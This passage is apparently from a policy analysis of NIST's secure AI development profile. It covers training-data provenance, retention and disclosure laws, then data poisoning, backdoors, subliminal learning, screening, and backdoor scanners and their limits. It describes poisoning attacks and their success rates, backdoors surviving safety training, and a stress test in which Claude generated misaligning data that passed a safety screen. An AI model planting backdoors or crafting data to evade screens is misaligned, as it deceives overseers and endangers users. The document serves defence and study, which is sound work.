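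A larger follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 public datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts datasets and the other counts content, but they suggest that restrictions are often lost when people combine and republish data. Licensing is outside the Profile's scope, but a warning about a source's security could be lost in the same way. A developer that records only a dataset's download site would miss both the licence restrictions and the security warning.

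A developer can answer much of the objection by recording the search as well as its result. An entry such as "Unknown, after checking the hosting page, the accompanying paper and our download logs" lets a customer judge how thorough the search was. The Profile would be stronger if PW.3.2 included this practice.

### Keeping the data itself

A provenance record can lead an investigator to a suspect dataset, but the investigator then needs to read the data itself. The Profile recognises the value of this in RV.3.1.N1, but makes storing the data a consideration rather than a recommendation in PS.1.2.C1. PS.3.1 covers archiving the "necessary" files for each release but doesn't specify that these include training data. A developer can therefore follow all the recommendations, delete its data after training, and have no data to examine when a fault appears later.

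There are good reasons not to firmly recommend retention. Large datasets cost money to store, a licence may require deletion when it expires, and old personal data can leak. In comments on NIST's separate Generative AI Profile, BSA asked the agency to acknowledge the privacy problems of keeping even documentation for a long time. SP 800-218A excludes privacy and intellectual property from its scope, so it offers no method for weighing these drawbacks against the value of an investigation.

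A developer that has to delete the data can still keep a hash of every record. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a range of options, from storing a single address for the whole dataset to encoding each record so that someone can later check whether a particular example was in the training set. At the time, Google had not decided how much detail to keep. Suppose researchers publish a poisoned forum post after the company in the example has deleted its pages. If the company kept only the forum's address, it knows only that it might have used the post. If it kept a hash of each page, it can hash the published copy and look for a match. This works only if the two copies are identical, and the company would still need the original data to find a poisoned page that nobody has yet identified.

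### Disclosure to customers and the public

Disclosure is optional under the Profile, but the European Union and California have made some of it a legal duty.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission published a template in July 2025 in which providers name the large public datasets they used and describe private ones in more general terms. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower threshold for small companies. They also report whether they used data from their users or from other models.

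California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to the public in the state since the start of 2022, and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary includes the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law can also apply to a developer that fine-tunes an existing system and materially changes its performance. The company in the example might therefore have to publish a summary if it offered its model to the public in California.

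Both laws require more publication than the Profile does, but less detail. A list of leading domains would not let a customer trace a particular page, and a high-level summary may leave out the 500 pages of unknown origin. A company following PW.3.2 would have both pieces of information in its own records, but would have to show them to a customer only if a contract required it.

Publishing more detail also carries some risk. BSA argued, in response to an early NIST outline for public AI documentation, that specific information about training data could give attackers a "roadmap". A full list of web addresses, for example, would help someone planning the attack on expired domains. A producer could limit the risk by giving customers detailed records under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only a summary.

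In July 2026, NIST released a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). According to NIST, the project covers documentation for models and datasets and lists fields that developers should or could include. NIST intends to submit the finished text to a standards organisation, which may change it before adopting it. An agreed set of fields would give producers a common way to make the disclosure that the Profile leaves optional.

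## Data poisoning: screening data and testing the model

An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a prompt contains a particular trigger. Hashes and provenance records can't rule this out, so the Profile also includes tasks for inspecting the data and examining the resulting model.

### A risk that enters during development

The Profile covers data poisoning because poisoning alters a model's weights before release. Every copy of the model carries the altered weights, and deleting the malicious examples after training does not change them.

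Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted in 0.1% of the data for a model's first stage of training survived the harmless later stages that turned the model into an agent. Each test allowed 32 attempts, and the attack succeeded at least once in 92.7% of tests with one type of trigger and in 10.5% with another.

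PW.1.1, a high-priority task, covers risk modelling, in which developers work out who might attack a system and how. Booth and colleagues recommend including AI-specific threats, such as poisoned training data, supply chain attacks and misconfigured data pipelines. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on forum pages would note that anyone who can post on those forums can write some of its training data.

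Two considerations under the same task apply later. Developers might update the risk model for new versions and derivatives, and might check that the model doesn't make significant security decisions without a human involved. Human involvement would limit the damage from a backdoor that every other check missed.

### Analysing data before use

Under PW.3.1, also a high priority, developers should analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before they train, fine-tune, align or test a model with it, and then reduce any risks they find. The second recommendation, R2, is to choose suitable methods for analysing and altering the data, such as anomaly detection, bias detection, data cleaning, curation, filtering, sanitisation, fact-checking and noise reduction. C1 suggests having a person examine the data too, for instance with exploratory data analysis, which uses charts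 and summaries to reveal unexpected patterns.

Unlike bias and homogeneity, poisoning is deliberate. For example, the training data for a model that detects fraudulent emails is biased if the people labelling it were too quick to mark messages from one country as fraud. It is homogeneous if nearly all the examples are in English, and the model may then miss fraud in Spanish. It is poisoned if a criminal has added fraudulent messages labelled as safe. The remedies can conflict, because collecting emails from more sources would make the data more varied but also give attackers more places to add poisoned examples.

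Bias is an odd item for this list because the Profile covers only cybersecurity risk. But PW.3's stated purpose is to keep out data likely to harm the model's cybersecurity, which suggests that bias counts when an attacker could exploit it, as in the email example. Bias in a model that ranks job applicants would mostly fall under NIST's other guidance.

The methods in R2 have different purposes. Anomaly detection could find poisoned examples that look unlike the rest of the data. Data cleaning and noise reduction mainly deal with accidental errors, and fact-checking helps only when the poisoned data consists of false statements. SP 800-218A leaves the choice of method to the developer and sets no standard for how much poisoned data screening should catch.

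### Why a percentage limit misleads

A developer might reasonably set that standard as a percentage and accept a dataset if the share of suspicious material is small enough. Such a limit assumes that the success of an attack depends on the proportion of poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

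The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training data in the study was about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column below shows how many such documents would fit under a limit of 0.001% of the training data:

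| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents within a 0.001% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,547 |

For the smallest model, the limit is strict enough because it would admit only 71 documents, fewer than the number with which the attack failed. For the largest model, the same limit would admit six times as many documents as the attack needed. A limit set as a number of documents would not loosen as the dataset grew.

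Screening could still help despite this result, even if it missed some of the poisoned documents. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few to work. The attacker could respond by planting 1,000, and the filter would then have to remove 90%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would contain 260 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand clean documents would send about 260,000 of them to the human reviewers suggested in C1, along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

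Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated ones might take more poison. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did survive this training, but the poison made up 0.1% of the dataset, or about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used.

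### How well screening works

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best recent evidence in favour of screening. They tried to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning a model on it would cause failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They built the method on one set of models and datasets, then tested its predictions on more capable models and different datasets.

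An AI auditor first samples 100 to 200 rows from a dataset of 1,000 and reports any harmful patterns. A second step scores how consistently the data encourages a particular failure and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with how often that failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already showed it.

Given one case in which the failure emerged and one in which it did not, the method assigned the first a higher risk about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models that read 100 examples and made a prediction without the structured procedure scored between 48% and 65%.

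Chen and colleagues also used the scores to filter data, and caught harmful rows that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had passed. Models trained on UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, generally did better on multiple-choice tests of behaviour when the data had been filtered this way. In simulated conversations, measured misbehaviour rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

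These results support screening small fine-tuning sets, which a company can examine closely. They provide little evidence about backdoors, which Chen and colleagues did not test, or about poisoned data that is rare. When the researchers added harmful rows to real datasets, those rows made up at least 10% of the total, so an auditor who sampled 200 rows would almost certainly see some of them. If 250 poisoned documents were among 260 million, a sample of 200 would have about one chance in 5,000 of including any.

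A capable attacker may also design data to pass the screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude produced training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data, so examining a suspect dataset separately is not always enough.

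### Traits that pass through filtered data

Sometimes the data contains no visible sign of a problem for a screen to find. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

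The effect depends on several conditions. Clarke and colleagues explain that the teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and found other conditions. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The student picked up the trait most strongly when this addition was medium-sized, and did not pick it up when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

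For the trait to show, the student also generally had to receive the same standing instructions in testing as in training. In one experiment, a student whose teacher loved wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under matching instructions, up from 8.9% before fine-tuning. With no instructions, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour dependably. But Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the same limits may not apply to that service.

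Filtering by content can't stop this kind of transfer, which happened even when the training data contained only numbers. Provenance records are more useful. A company that fine-tunes a model on generated replies can check them to see whether the model that wrote the replies shares a starting point with the one it is training and, if so, use a different generator.

### Why access controls and encryption are not enough

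In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) argues that most risks to AI data are familiar. Existing standards cover theft and leaks through access controls, monitoring and encryption. Sherman identifies two exceptions, poisoned training data and backdoors in neural networks. For these, organisations need ways to filter poisoned examples out of their data and test how a model behaves.

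Encryption doesn't help if a web page the developer chose to collect is malicious, because it protects poisoned data just as it protects clean data. Access controls are more useful than Sherman's summary suggests, because they can stop an intruder or a dishonest contractor from poisoning an approved dataset by changing its labels. They can't help if the data was poisoned before the developer collected it.

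The Profile, published 14 months earlier, largely matches the division Sherman proposes. It deals with unauthorised changes in PS.1.2 and gives screening its own high-priority task, PW.3.1, which a developer can't satisfy by securing its storage. PW.7.2, on scanning models, covers the other exception. The Profile therefore includes the defences that Sherman says existing practice leaves out. It gives developers less help in applying them, because R2 lists general techniques and the evidence for screening is strongest where datasets are small and harmful examples are common.

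### Adversarial samples

PW.3.3, a medium-priority task, is to include adversarial samples, such as fraudulent emails with misspellings meant to fool the model, in the training and testing data. Training on correctly labelled examples can teach the model to resist similar tricks, and testing on different ones shows whether it does.

Adding adversarial samples to the training data mainly protects against people who attack the model through its inputs. It is a weak defence against an unknown backdoor, because a developer can't include a trigger it hasn't discovered. The samples could also teach the model the mistake they were meant to prevent if someone mislabels them or copies them into the wrong dataset. SP 800-218A recommends testing the samples and putting guardrails on their use. A developer could store them separately and label them clearly, so that the screening under PW.3.1 doesn't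 mistake them for an attack.

### Scanning the model for backdoors

If poisoned data passes screening, the developer has another chance to find the poisoning by testing the model. PW.7.2, a high-priority task, includes a recommendation to scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. The task falls under a practice on reviewing human-readable code, which is an awkward fit because people can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Malware scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model file, but not a backdoor learned from data, because it contains no code.

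In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for this second kind. It relies on three signs that its researchers observed in backdoored models:

- The model concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.
- The model tends to reproduce fragments of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger.
- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.

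The scanner first gets the model to reproduce text it has memorised. It then picks out recurring phrases, scores each one against the three signs and ranks the most likely triggers. The developer doesn't need to know what the backdoor does or do any further training.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is good evidence that detection can work, but the clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13. On six models with a more variable backdoor that made them write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all.

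Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model's files, so a customer who can only access a model over the internet can't use it and has to rely on the producer. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, fewer than a dual-use foundation model has.

Other researchers have found weaknesses in this approach. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a trigger scanner on 18 models that misbehaved on a particular task and had no trigger phrase. The scanner could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones, and it gave the typical poisoned model a slightly lower suspicion score than the typical clean one. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 unprompted outputs from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. A score that compared the suspect model with another model made that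 output stand out, which suggests that combining methods could help.

A different technique examines a model's internal activity as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled experiments, simple detectors recognised almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, in some cases without any information about the trigger. Developers could use such detectors in testing, but they would work only if a test happened to set off the backdoor, so they may be more useful after release.

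### Retesting and rolling back

PW.8.2, another high-priority task, covers testing the running model. Its second recommendation is to retest whenever developers retrain a model or add new data sources. The finding by Clarke and colleagues strongly supports doing this even when the new data is clean. A developer might test a model trained on a small purchased dataset, find nothing wrong, and then add its own harmless examples, after which the backdoor starts to work and the earlier test result no longer applies.

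Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models performed about as well on standard tests as clean ones. Retesting for poisoning therefore has to include searching both the combined data and the new model for backdoors.

RV.2.2 covers how to respond if a developer finds a vulnerability. Booth and colleagues recommend setting criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and taking into account the time and expense of rebuilding a model. They also suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue the work by other means.

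The amount of retraining needed depends on where the poison entered. Suppose a company fine-tunes a purchased model in March and again in June. If the poison came with the June data, the company can return to the March version, remove the bad examples and repeat the June fine-tuning, which takes fairly little compute. If the poison was in the purchased model's original training data, the March version has the same backdoor, so the company would have to switch to a different model or wait for the supplier to train a new one. For a model of 13 billion parameters, that training could mean processing 260 billion tokens.
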